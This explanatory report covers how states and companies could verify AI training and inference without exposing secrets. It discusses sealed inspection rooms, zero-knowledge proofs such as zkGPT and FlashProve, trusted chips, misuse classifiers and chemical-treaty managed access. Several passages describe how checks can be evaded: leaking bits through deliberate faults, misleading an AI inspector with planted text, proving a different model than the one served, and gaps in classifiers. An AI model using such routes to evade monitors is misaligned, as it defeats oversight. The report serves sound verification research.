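Inspectors cannot put a tap on a data centre they do not know about. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of AI chips from the factory until their destruction, so that nobody could quietly assemble a large number of them. Chips already in use are a problem because inspectors would have to find them. Satellite images, suppliers' records and whistleblowers could help, but a state might hide a data centre underground or spread the work over many small sites.

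Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across many small data centres will become almost as efficient as training in one large one. If so, inspectors will have to cover many more sites, including small ones. Computer chips also don't emit the kind of radiation that helps inspectors look for plutonium, so an unregistered chip in a warehouse is hard to notice.

### Broken or cheating?

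When a recomputed answer does not match the host's, the host may have lied, but the cause may also be a software bug, a missing record or a cosmic ray that changed one digit in memory. The inspector cannot tell which from the mismatch alone. Cankaya points out that the threat of discovery will not deter a host that can always blame a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if the inspector treats every malfunction as a violation.

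This problem is worse for data centres than for warhead inspections because of the scale. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even a very low fault rate could produce unexplained failures daily.

Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, then following agreed steps that reveal more and more until the cause is clear. The draft leaves those steps to the negotiators. Baker and colleagues list some options, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation or a temporary shutdown of the machines. Each step is likely to expose more of an honest host's data.

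The inspector's computer could also send information to the inspector by disagreeing on purpose, because the room releases a verdict only when the computers agree. Each deliberate fault can leak one bit about the data in the room. Cankaya suggests an agreed limit on the number of faults, with an investigation if the inspector's equipment exceeds it. The limit would have to be high enough to allow for real malfunctions and low enough to keep the total leak small, and nobody has yet said what it should be.

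### What was the work for?

Recomputation can show that an approved model gave a certain answer to a certain question, but not whether the person who asked was writing a safety manual or planning an attack. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Deciding what a conversation was for requires judgement, whereas checking a model against a list of approved models is mechanical.

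An AI inspector could read the sampled data inside the sealed room. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a version of Anthropic's Claude used readings such as power use and memory activity to judge whether the machines were doing training or inference. Another system, Agentic Witnessing, reads private files and can output only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

Each answer is one of four options, so it gives the inspector at most two bits of information. But the answers are only as reliable as the AI's judgement, and the data may contain text written to mislead the AI. Cankaya's sealed room could run any screening program the parties agree on, but the draft does not specify one.

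## Can mathematics or sealed chips replace the inspector?

The sealed room in Cankaya's design needs guards, several groups of computers and a regular supply of samples. The two sides could do without much of this if the host's own machines produced evidence that nobody could fake. Cryptographers hope to provide such evidence with zero-knowledge proofs, which a host could attach to an AI model's answers. Chip makers offer trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that run code privately and sign a statement of what they ran.

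### How a provider proves an answer

A customer who pays for a large AI model cannot easily tell whether the provider has used a smaller one to save money. An inspector who wants to know whether an approved model is in use has the same problem. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, write the claim that the provider has to prove as

*y* = *f*(*x*, *w*)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the answer, *w* is the model's weights and *f* is the calculation that the model performs. The provider keeps *w* secret but shows that the equation holds for the weights it committed to beforehand. In outline, a proof of this kind works as follows:

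1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the model on the question and keeps the intermediate results.
3. It commits to those results too.
4. It hashes the commitments to get random numbers, which decide what the proof has to check. The provider cannot pick convenient numbers, because changing a commitment changes them all.
5. It works out the responses to those checks, masks them so that they reveal nothing about the weights, and sends them as the proof.
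6. The customer or inspector checks the proof on their own computer, using only the commitment, the question, the answer and the proof.

A checker can use random numbers to check a calculation without repeating all of it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose table *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), table *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the provider says that their product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and uses them to shrink *B* and *C* to one column each. *B* becomes 65 (1 × 5 + 10 × 6) and 87, and *C* becomes 239 and 543. Multiplying *A* by the shrunken *B* also gives 239 and 543, so the claim passes. If the provider had written 23 instead of 22, *C* would have shrunk to 249 and 543, and the claim would have failed.

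For tables with a thousand rows and columns, the full multiplication takes a billion steps, while this check takes about three million. Real proof systems use more elaborate checks of the same general kind. In those systems, the checker sees commitments and masked results instead of the tables.

Proof systems can handle only addition and multiplication, but language models also use division, square roots and exponentials. Qu and colleagues let the provider supply the result of such a step and then prove it is correct. For example, the square root of 150 rounds to 12 because 150 lies between 11.5² (132.25) and 12.5² (156.25). Checking those limits takes only multiplication and a comparison. For exponentials, the proof shows that the result appears in a table of all possible values.

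One of the Sandia panel's objections to comparing the marble protocol with cryptography was that an interactive proof convinces only the people who took part. Step 4 also overcomes this objection, because a hash supplies the random numbers and anyone, including other governments, can check the same proof later.

### What it costs

The usual test case is GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with about 124 million weights in its smallest version. Qu and colleagues found that ZKML, an earlier system, needed 67 minutes to prove a GPT-2 calculation. Theirs took 21.8 seconds on a 16-core server. Progress since then has been fast:

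| System | Model | Proving time or speed | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds for one token | 101 KB | 0.35 seconds |
| NANOZK (2026) | GPT-2 scale | 43 seconds | 6.9 KB, apparently for one layer | 0.02 seconds |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | 174 tokens a minute | 10.7 MB for 512 tokens | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | 27 MB for 512 tokens | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
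| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 6,600 tokens a minute | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the teams used different hardware and proved different things. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) gives each layer of the model its own proof. If 6.9 KB is the size for one layer, GPT-2's twelve layers would need about 83 KB, which is close to zkGPT's figure. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepProve* that zkGPT covers only a single token, while their system covers every token in an answer. Their system does this by proving that the finished answer is correct, which takes less computation than proving each step that produced it. The proof sizes come from the project's software page, Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve*.

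The largest speedup came in November 2026, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Proving 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick had previously taken 14.3 hours, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

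Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes the speed to three design choices. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token, and the computation FlashProve needs grows with the smaller number. FlashProve proves many requests together after the model has answered them. It feeds the weights to the chip a piece at a time, so one chip is enough. The nine-second figure depends on proving 24 requests at once, which takes almost four minutes. A 1,024-token request proved by itself takes about one minute.

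The provider also has to spend about 39 minutes preparing the commitment, which then covers some 16 million requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

Proving an answer still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as producing it, so nobody is likely to prove every answer soon. A provider could instead commit to all its answers and prove a random sample. If it used an extra 10% of its computing for proofs, the upper end of Cankaya's target for a complete system, it could prove about one answer in 720. That would quickly expose a provider that often substituted another model, but one that did so for only ten answers would have little more than a 1% chance of being caught.

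FlashProve also accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, roughly 750 words, and many uses of AI involve far longer texts. These limits may not last. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop on AI verification, describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### Who has to trust what

Proofs avoid the information barrier's worst problem, which is that both sides depend on the same machine. The host makes the proof on its own computers, and the inspector checks it on separate ones. The inspector still has to trust the checking program, and the host has to trust the proving program not to leak.

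Anthropic has done more for the inspector's side of this than for the host's. Its AI model Claude helped build the system, and Constantin reports that Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol accepts true claims, rejects false ones and reveals nothing else. It also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, and the fast program for daily use gave the same result in every test.

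Pogorelec notes two gaps. Anthropic does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same protocol. The proving program also has no computer-checked guarantees, so people have to audit it by hand. A mistake in that program should not make a sound checker accept a false proof, but it could expose the host's weights.

The proof also does not hide the model's structure, by design. In zkGPT's equation, only *w* is secret. The checker knows *f*, which includes the number of layers and how they fit together. All the systems in the table were tested on models with a published structure, so the tests provide little evidence of how well a company could protect a secret one. Cryptographers are working on proofs that hide the structure too.

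The question *x* is also public. This reveals nothing new to customers checking their own answers, but it would let an inspector read other people's conversations. The provider could in principle hide the questions and answers behind commitments too and prove only that they obey some rule, but somebody would have to write that rule as a calculation.

The proof may also cover a different calculation from the one that produced the customer's answer. AI chips normally work with rounded decimals, whereas zkGPT first converts all the weights to whole numbers. Qu and colleagues found that this conversion barely affected GPT-2's ability to predict text. But if a provider served the decimal version to customers and proved the whole-number version, the answers would sometimes differ.

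### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Statistical checks, such as the DiFR method in Amodo's pilot, need far less computing. In one common approach, the provider saves a small fingerprint of the model's intermediate results with each answer. Later, a checker who has the weights runs the same text through the model and tests whether the results match the fingerprint closely enough. This takes about as much computing as producing the original answer, or less, because the checker can process all the words of a finished answer at once.

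The saving has two drawbacks. First, someone other than the provider has to run the model, which again requires a sealed room or a trusted third party. Second, the guarantee is weaker, because cheating within the tolerance can go undetected. Faking a zkGPT proof should take around 2<sup>100</sup> steps, which is far beyond any computer. A statistical check can easily detect large substitutions but offers no comparable protection against small ones.

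*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) takes an approach between the two, adding a check on the server's work to methods that let the server process a request without being able to read it. On a model with seven billion weights, this was about 15 times as fast as a zero-knowledge proof, again with a weaker guarantee. The approach is attractive for monitoring because it hides the customer's question from the company that answers it, but it would also hide the question from any safety filter the company runs.

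### Proving test results and training

Proofs can cover a whole set of answers. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed that a developer run a committed model on a set of test questions, prove each output, and package the proofs into a certificate of the score. Outsiders could then check a safety test without getting the weights, and later confirm that the model serving customers is the one that was tested. At FlashProve's speed, one chip would take about 2.6 hours to prove a thousand full-length answers, and the proofs would fill 19 gigabytes.

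This protects the developer's secrets but not the tester's, because the developer has to see the questions in order to run them.

Training is much harder to prove than inference, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. A training run repeats the model's calculation on a huge amount of text and also calculates changes to the weights after each batch. If proving training had the same 72-fold overhead as FlashProve, proving a three-month run on the same machines would take 18 years. Researchers have started with smaller jobs, such as fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. *zkLoRA* (2025) proves a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and adjusts only a small addition to them. Such proofs might one day show that a company altered an approved model only in an approved way, but they are still far from being able to verify how anyone built a frontier model.

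### A chip that signs for its work

A trusted execution environment can keep both sides' secrets, and it runs the model at close to normal speed because the chip does the work only once. A private safety test would go roughly like this:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that runs the test and releases only the score.
2. The chip loads the program into its sealed area and calculates a hash of it.
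3. The chip signs a report containing the hash and a random number from the tester, which shows that the report is new. It uses a key that the manufacturer built into it.
4. Both sides check the signature against the manufacturer's records, and the hash against the program they agreed on.
5. The developer then sends the key that unlocks its model, and the tester sends the key that unlocks the questions.
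6. The program runs the test, releases the signed score and deletes the rest.

This is an information barrier on a chip. The program could also be an AI inspector such as Agentic Witnessing, which can give only four answers.

AI companies are interested in the same hardware to protect their own systems. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a scheme that Anthropic published with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025. A security chip measures each stage of a server's start-up, and a separate server releases the keys only if the measurements match. Anthropic and Pattern Labs called it "just a sketch of our research to start a conversation". Lucid Computing's testbed goes further by exposing real servers to deliberate attacks.

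Ordinary audits do not yet use any of these methods. According to noze, the evidence companies can offer auditors today is a log of what their systems did, and Amazon's Bedrock, a service that hosts AI models, does not record requests and answers unless the customer turns logging on. A log is much weaker evidence than a signed report or a proof, because the company being audited usually controls it.

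### Whose chip is it?

A signed report is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it and the company that made the chip. If the company kept copies of the signing keys, or a government forced it to hand them over, someone could sign a report about a program that never ran. Most advanced AI chips come from American companies, so China would have to trust a company that answers to American law. The United States would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Neither country can confirm that a chip is trustworthy by looking inside it.

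The host is a different danger because the chip is in its own building. Companies designed sealed computing mainly to keep a rented machine's operator or other software from reading the customer's data, not to withstand a state that can take the machine apart in a laboratory. Researchers have broken hardware of this kind, and noze notes that Nvidia's own paper on the H100's sealed mode excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its protections.

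Sealed chips may still be good enough for a company that wants to reassure its customers, or for a regulator that trusts the manufacturer. Between rivals, they make more sense as one layer among several, which is how Baker and colleagues treat them. Guards and seals around the machine would make physical attacks harder but would also bring back some of the inspection that the chips were supposed to replace.

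### Somebody has to write down the property

The warhead experiments needed a genuine warhead for comparison and had to allow for small differences between warheads. A copy of an AI model's weights is identical to the original, so a published hash can serve as the template, and there is no need to allow for differences or guard a reference object. The hash does not show that the model is safe, just as a template does not show that the first warhead was real. But testers can examine the model that the hash commits to, and every later proof then refers to that same model.

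One advantage of a reference warhead was that nobody had to define a warhead, because the object itself was the definition. A proof or a sealed program can check only a property that someone has written down exactly. It could check that an answer came from a model on the approved list, but not that the answer doesn't help anyone make a biological weapon, because nobody has defined that property exactly.

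The nearest substitute is a second AI model that classifies answers as safe or dangerous. A provider could run this classifier in a sealed chip, or prove mathematically how it classified each answer. The inspector would then know that the classifier had classified an answer as safe. This is useful if the provider might otherwise switch the classifier off, but the inspector would not know whether the classification was correct.

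Proofs and signed reports also can't show a regulator work that nobody asked a machine to prove. Razzaq suggests that regulators might use FlashProve to confirm that hardware is serving customers, in support of rules that slow AI development. Valid proofs could support that claim only if the regulator also knew the machines' total computing capacity and could account for nearly all of it. Otherwise, a data centre might prove every answer from one rack of chips while another rack trained a banned model.

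Security features inside the chips could narrow this gap if each chip kept a signed record of everything it did, including jobs its owner didn't declare. But these records would cover only chips that had the features and that the inspector knew about.

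## Can an AI service catch dangerous use without reading everyone's conversations?

AI companies already run classifiers on their customers' conversations, partly to stop people from using models to make biological or chemical weapons or to carry out serious cyberattacks. In the warhead analogy, the customer is the host, with private conversations to protect, and the company is the inspector. Unlike a warhead inspector, who starts with no access, the company owns the computers and by default could read everything.

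The companies worry about very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI has warned that its next models might help people with little scientific training create biological weapons (Fortune, 2025). In 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, after Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

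### From a classifier to a human reader

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes screening conversations with separate AI models, trained from written rules about what to allow and block. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), that system refused 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23% more computing, which limited its use.

The next version judged each question together with its answer. Anthropic found that this more than halved successful attacks on the safeguards but required 50% more computing power. It therefore split the work into two stages. A check that uses little computing power screens every exchange, and a more accurate classifier examines only those the first check flags, about 5.5% of the total according to an explainer from United Nations University. The complete system refuses 0.05% of real traffic. In a million exchanges, the first stage would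 flag about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so most of the 500 are probably false alarms.

None of this requires a person to read a conversation. In the information barrier analogy, the classifier makes the secret measurement and the flag is the output. If a flag only triggers a refusal, the conversation stays as private as it was before, but the customer loses privacy when a flag leads a person to read the conversation.

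OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens when the system detects possible violence in ChatGPT. Trained staff review the flagged conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated tools can miss intent and nuance. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. Users can appeal. OpenAI does not say how many conversations its staff read, and outsiders would need that figure to judge how much the process reduces users' privacy.

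### The same question from two people

Plutonium gives off the same radiation whatever its owner intends, so a warhead inspector can detect it without knowing the intent. Catching misuse of an AI service is harder because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question about a virus. No amount of computing can distinguish two identical questions, whereas an inspector can distinguish two slightly different warheads by measuring them for longer.

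Companies can still choose how much their classifiers block. In August 2026, Anthropic described retraining the biology classifier for its model Fable 5 to block many fewer harmless requests. The classifier still generally blocks dual-use research, which is legitimate work that could also help an attacker, so some refusals that frustrate honest scientists are deliberate. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that Fable 5's safeguards pass a request to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. This suggests that broad rules affect many more people than narrow ones, although the figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many exchanges and these safeguards also cover cybersecurity and chemistry.

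An AI service can also reduce false alarms by knowing who its users are. SecurityBrief Asia reported in June 2026 that Anthropic would give a small number of biology researchers a version of its Mythos 5 model without the biology and chemistry safeguards. These researchers would avoid the safeguards' false alarms but give up their anonymity.

The remaining option is to look at more of what a customer does. A series of requests can reveal a purpose that no single request would, but the monitor then has to store the earlier ones. By contrast, the AVNG, the Russian-built plutonium instrument, could erase its data as soon as its lights showed the result.

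### Who keeps the conversations?

Many businesses have negotiated zero data retention, under which the AI company discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. This arrangement has exceptions. For example, Anthropic reserves the right to keep data from its coding tool, Claude Code, when it needs the data to comply with the law or combat misuse.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended the arrangement for the company's most capable models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic now keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, because espionage and extortion campaigns may show up only across many requests. It then deletes them unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. By default, no staff can read the data. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag, and each access is recorded in a log they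 cannot alter. SecurityBrief Asia reported that the company also expected retention to reduce false alarms, so closer monitoring might benefit some customers.

Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that storing their data this way would break privacy rules, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews an alternative for such customers, Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's conversations. The conversations stay on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's, encrypted so that only the customer's keys can unlock them. The customer receives any alert in full, and OpenAI sees only its category and severity. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for staff to review and report. The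 Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

Anthropic moved in the same direction in September with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which describes a system that lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts. Automated checks analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyber or biological weapons work and for stolen passwords. The flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers therefore have to staff the alert queue themselves.

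This is a sensible way to catch a thief with a stolen password or a rogue bank employee. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker, because the attacker would receive the alarm. Anthropic reduces that risk by limiting the system to eligible customers. Until the system was ready, the company also gave those customers zero retention on Fable 5, which by its own reasoning meant weaker monitoring.

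### A monitor inside the sealed area

Encryption protects stored conversations, but the model has to process readable text. Confidential inference runs the model in a trusted execution environment, the sealed area of a chip described earlier, so that even the company operating the service cannot see the text. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service designed along these lines. Because the company cannot read conversations to look for misuse, any monitor has to run inside the sealed area and send out as little information as possible.

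Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in sealed hardware, has built a monitor of this kind. According to Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ*, safeguards in its chat service compare the model's answers with part of its usage policy. If an answer breaks the rules, Tinfoil receives a one-bit flag and the conversation's ID number. The text and the type of violation never leave the sealed hardware. Tinfoil publishes the code, and its software checks a signed report from the chip before sending any data, so outsiders can examine what the monitor does, though they still have to trust the chip makers.

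This is the closest that any of these services comes to the warhead barrier's red or green light:

| Service | Where the conversations are | What the company learns from a flag | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | With Anthropic or a cloud provider | Whatever its reviewers read | A few approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account | Flags go to the customer | The customer's staff |
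| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's under the customer's keys | Category and severity | The customer's staff |
| Tinfoil Chat | Sealed hardware, with backups that only the user can unlock | One bit and an ID number | The user |

The short output makes errors hard to correct. Tinfoil cannot open a flagged conversation to check whether the flag was right, and its *Privacy Policy* allows it to suspend or ban a user after repeated violations. Waiting for several flags works well if false alarms are random, but a virologist may trigger the same false alarm every week and look worse than an attacker who was flagged only once.

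Appeals can also undo some of the privacy. An OpenAI customer contesting a decision can share the relevant conversations, and may have no better way to prove its innocence. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 talk on private safeguards, OpenAI's Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

The information in small outputs also adds up. If OpenAI's alerts had eight categories and four severity levels (invented numbers), each alert could carry 5 bits, and a thousand could carry 5,000 bits. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI's design limits each signal but leaves open how to limit the total across repeated reviews.

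Shiina and colleagues propose making every disclosure visible to the user instead. Before any of a user's data leave the sealed area, their system records the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can inspect. They tested it on 723 tasks in which an AI agent used outside services. The log contained a matching entry for all 13,402 requests that the agent sent, and the tasks took 0.44% longer. However, they assume that the company will not hide extra information in a disclosure that looks innocent. Another drawback for misuse monitoring is that attackers could also read the log and learn that they had triggered an alarm.

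### Studying groups of users

Companies can also study what people do with AI without looking at individuals. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) introduced a system in which an AI model summarises what each user asked for, leaving out personal details. The system then groups similar requests and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. Finally, another model grades each group's summary from 1 to 5 for privacy.

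These protections depend on AI models following their instructions, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) reports extracting private information from such summaries. *Urania* (2025) replaces them with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. In its simplest form, the guarantee compares a set of conversations *D* with a set *D*′ that lacks one of them. For any set of possible outputs *O*, the summarising system *M* must satisfy

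Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*]

A small *ε* means that adding or removing one conversation hardly changes what the system is likely to publish. This protects a lone attacker as well as it protects innocent users. Suppose an analyst uses the summaries to look for one dangerous conversation and accepts a false alarm one time in a thousand. With *ε* = 1, the analyst would detect a real one at most 2.7 times in a thousand, which is almost useless. Group summaries therefore cannot find one person planning an attack, though they could reveal a new kind of abuse that hundreds of accounts share.

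### What each mistake costs

Loss of privacy can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who expects a stranger to read a question about an illness or a crime may decide not to ask it, even if the reviewers behave perfectly. This chilling effect is hard to measure because nobody records the questions people don't ask. Monitoring also harms innocent users when it mistakes harmless use for dangerous use. OpenAI acknowledges that people ask about violence for historical, educational and preventive reasons, and that the line between harmless and harmful use can be subtle.

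*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that courts can subpoena the chats OpenAI keeps, so stored conversations can also reach people the user never expected to read them. While fighting one such order, OpenAI wrote that it planned encryption that would make ChatGPT messages inaccessible to everyone but the user, "even OpenAI". Its reviewers could then no longer read flagged conversations, as they do now.

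The safety argument is that a single missed case could kill thousands of people. Suppose that one exchange in a billion would lead to an attack on that scale and that the classifier would catch it. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, preventing the attack would mean refusing about 500,000 exchanges, nearly all of them by mistake. That is clearly justified if each mistake only leaves someone without an answer, but much less clearly so if staff read all 500,000 conversations.

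Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a company should do after it flags a conversation. Automatic refusal withholds the dangerous help with little loss of privacy, but a determined attacker can try again, which is the best reason to have human reviewers. A company could refuse on weak evidence and let reviewers read a conversation only on much stronger evidence, though it would still have to decide what counts as strong.

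### Models without an operator

All these systems need a company between the user and the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it in private, and the developer cannot take the copies back. Tinfoil's service for programmers offers such models, including Kimi K3 and versions of DeepSeek, and does not monitor their use. Monitoring would give limited protection, since customers could run the same models on their own machines.

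Monitoring hosted services reduces the risk only while hosted models can give dangerous help that downloadable models cannot. Once a downloadable model can give the same help, a better classifier at Anthropic or OpenAI will not stop people who use that model. Its developer's decision to publish the weights then matters more than monitoring hosted services.

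## Can inspectors enter an AI company or a biology laboratory without learning its secrets?

Instruments can check a container or a data cable, but someone has to be in the building to see what a row of steel tanks is connected to, or to ask the staff why they skipped a safety test. Unlike the AVNG, which could erase its measurements afterwards, an inspector will remember the visit, so the host has to limit what the inspector sees. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has detailed rules for doing this, known as managed access.

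### Managed access, step by step

A member state that suspects another of breaking the ban can request a challenge inspection. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that this can be at any site, whether or not the host has declared it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, sends the inspectors, and the host cannot refuse them. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the procedure:

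1. The accusing state marks the site on a map and says what it suspects. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its territory. None of them may come from either country.
2. The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another, which must contain the whole of the first. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's version becomes final.
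3. The host records the vehicles leaving the site until the inspectors arrive and take over. They can check departing vehicles, though not people or their private cars, and collect air, soil and wipe samples just outside the perimeter.
4. The host says which areas it considers sensitive, and the inspectors draw up a plan that starts with the least intrusive checks. They must get inside within 108 hours of reaching the country.
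5. The host may put away papers, log off computers and cover equipment. It may also insist on random selective access, in which the inspectors see only a set number of buildings or rooms but choose them themselves.
6. If the host withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway.
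7. The inspection ends after 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. The report covers only matters related to the treaty, but it also says how far the host cooperated.

Under step 6, the host can't use its right to hide things as a reason to refuse the inspection. The host has to explain whatever it covers, and inspectors will note a poor explanation in their report. The host can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of the final version, but the OPCW decides whether to do so.

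The timetable is generous to the host, because 12 hours' notice and 108 hours of travel and negotiation can keep inspectors out of a building for five days. The vehicle records and soil samples are meant to make that delay less useful to a violator.

Random selective access protects secrets well but is a weak way to search. If one building in 20 contains the evidence and the inspectors may choose five, they will miss it three times out of four. They have a much better chance of finding a large programme spread over many buildings.

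### A chemical test limited to a list

A sample from a factory can reveal more than a look at its machinery, because it might contain a new drug or a catalyst that competitors want to identify. The treaty therefore lets the host limit the analysis to checking for listed chemicals and the substances they break down into.

The inspectors' main instrument combines a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph sends the vaporised sample through a long, thin tube, and different chemicals come out at different times. The spectrometer then breaks the molecules into fragments and records the fragments' masses. The pattern of masses helps identify each chemical.

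The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* explains that software separates the patterns of chemicals that emerged together and compares them with a database of more than 5,000 compounds covered by the treaty. Inspectors can normally also search large general libraries, which could identify a company's other ingredients. In the restricted mode, often called "blinded", they cannot use those libraries, so they can identify only the chemicals in the treaty's database.

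This is an information barrier that, much like TRIS, compares a measurement with templates. But a warhead template is a secret measurement of the host's own weapon, and a match clears the host. The chemical templates describe what the treaty controls, so they reveal nothing about the host, and an unexpected match counts against it. Inspectors learn only that an innocent factory's sample contained nothing on the list, which makes the method very close to Garfinkel's ideal sniffer dog.

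It has also been used in practice, unlike the warhead instruments. The OPCW carried out eight to ten sampling missions a year around 2014, and some companies required the restricted mode. In these routine inspections, the plant's own staff take the samples, according to the OPCW's *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, but in a challenge inspection the inspectors would take them.

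The list is the main limitation. Blum and Mamidanna (2014) note in *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* that one entry in the treaty covers an infinite number of chemicals, so no database can contain them all. The OPCW's partner laboratories can work out the structure of a chemical that is in no database, but only by examining the information that the restricted mode hides.

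False alarms are the other problem. An impurity can look like a listed chemical, and an inspector using the restricted mode has less information to explain a surprising match. A mistaken accusation could cause a diplomatic crisis. The OPCW's partner laboratories lose their status if they report a single false positive in one of its proficiency tests.

The usual remedy is to send material to at least two outside laboratories. Inspectors divide each sample into eight portions. The host keeps one for its own tests, two are for analysis on site, and five are held in reserve. Once the reserve portions leave the country, the host relies on the laboratories' discretion, and no longer on the software, to protect its secrets.

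### A right that nobody has used

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Inspectors have only practised them, so nobody knows how well managed access would work in a real inspection of a state that was hiding something.

Syria was the obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. In April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people and injuring more than 500. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory". The OPCW has instead investigated the use of chemical weapons in Syria under other procedures.

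One explanation is that countries are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. This reluctance led Andersson Sundén and colleagues to propose automatic triggers for AI inspections. Better protection for the host's secrets would not remove it, because it comes from having to make the accusation.

### Why biology has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal inspection process. States share information voluntarily and consult one another about suspected violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the treaty failed to detect the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, which defectors revealed.

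Member states of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995. Britain had already run practice inspections at biological plants and broadly concluded that managed access could protect commercial secrets there too. Drug and biotechnology companies were less confident. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. Wasil and colleagues attribute the refusal to concerns about proprietary information, but the US government also argued that the inspections would not catch a country determined to cheat.

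These objections make each other harder to answer, because closer inspections would catch more cheats but also expose more secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the United States held that detecting cheating required more access than security allowed. The treaty's members set up another working group in 2022 to consider ways of strengthening it, including verification, but the treaty still has no inspectors.

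Some of the difficulty in biology comes from the material itself. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium to check whether any is missing, but weighing doesn't help much with something that grows. A bacterium that divides every half hour can become more than a billion in 15 hours, so a tiny sample may matter as much as a full tank. A pathogen stock can also fit in a freezer, whereas a chemical arsenal needs a lot of space and leaves residues in pipes and soil.

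A positive test also means less in biology. Laboratories keep dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines and diagnose patients, and grow them in the same equipment a weapons programme would use. An inspector who finds a listed pathogen still has to work out why it is there by looking at staff, records and research plans, which are the things a company most wants to protect.

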